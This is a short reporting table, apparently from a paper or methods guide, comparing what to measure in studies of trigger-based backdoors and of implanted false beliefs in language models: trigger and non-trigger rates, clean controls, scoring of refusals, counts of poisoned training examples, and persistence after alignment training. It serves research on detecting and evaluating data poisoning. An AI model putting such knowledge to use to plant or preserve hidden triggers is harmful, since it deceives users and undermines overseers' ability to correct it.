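| Behaviour | Rate of the false answer on the same questions with and without the trigger | Rate of the false answer on plain questions about the topic, with separate results for different formats and practical tasks |
| Control | The same rates in a model with matched clean training | The same rates in the original model and in one trained on a true version of the material |
| Scoring | Results for near misses and unrelated phrases, to show how precise the trigger is | Whether the score uses written answers or probabilities, and how it treats refusals and unclear answers |
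| Training data | Number and share of poisoned examples, and number of clean examples on the same topic | Number and share of false documents, and an estimate of how many true statements compete with them |
| Persistence, if claimed | Rates with and without the trigger after alignment training or a defence | Rates on direct questions and practical tasks after alignment training or correction |
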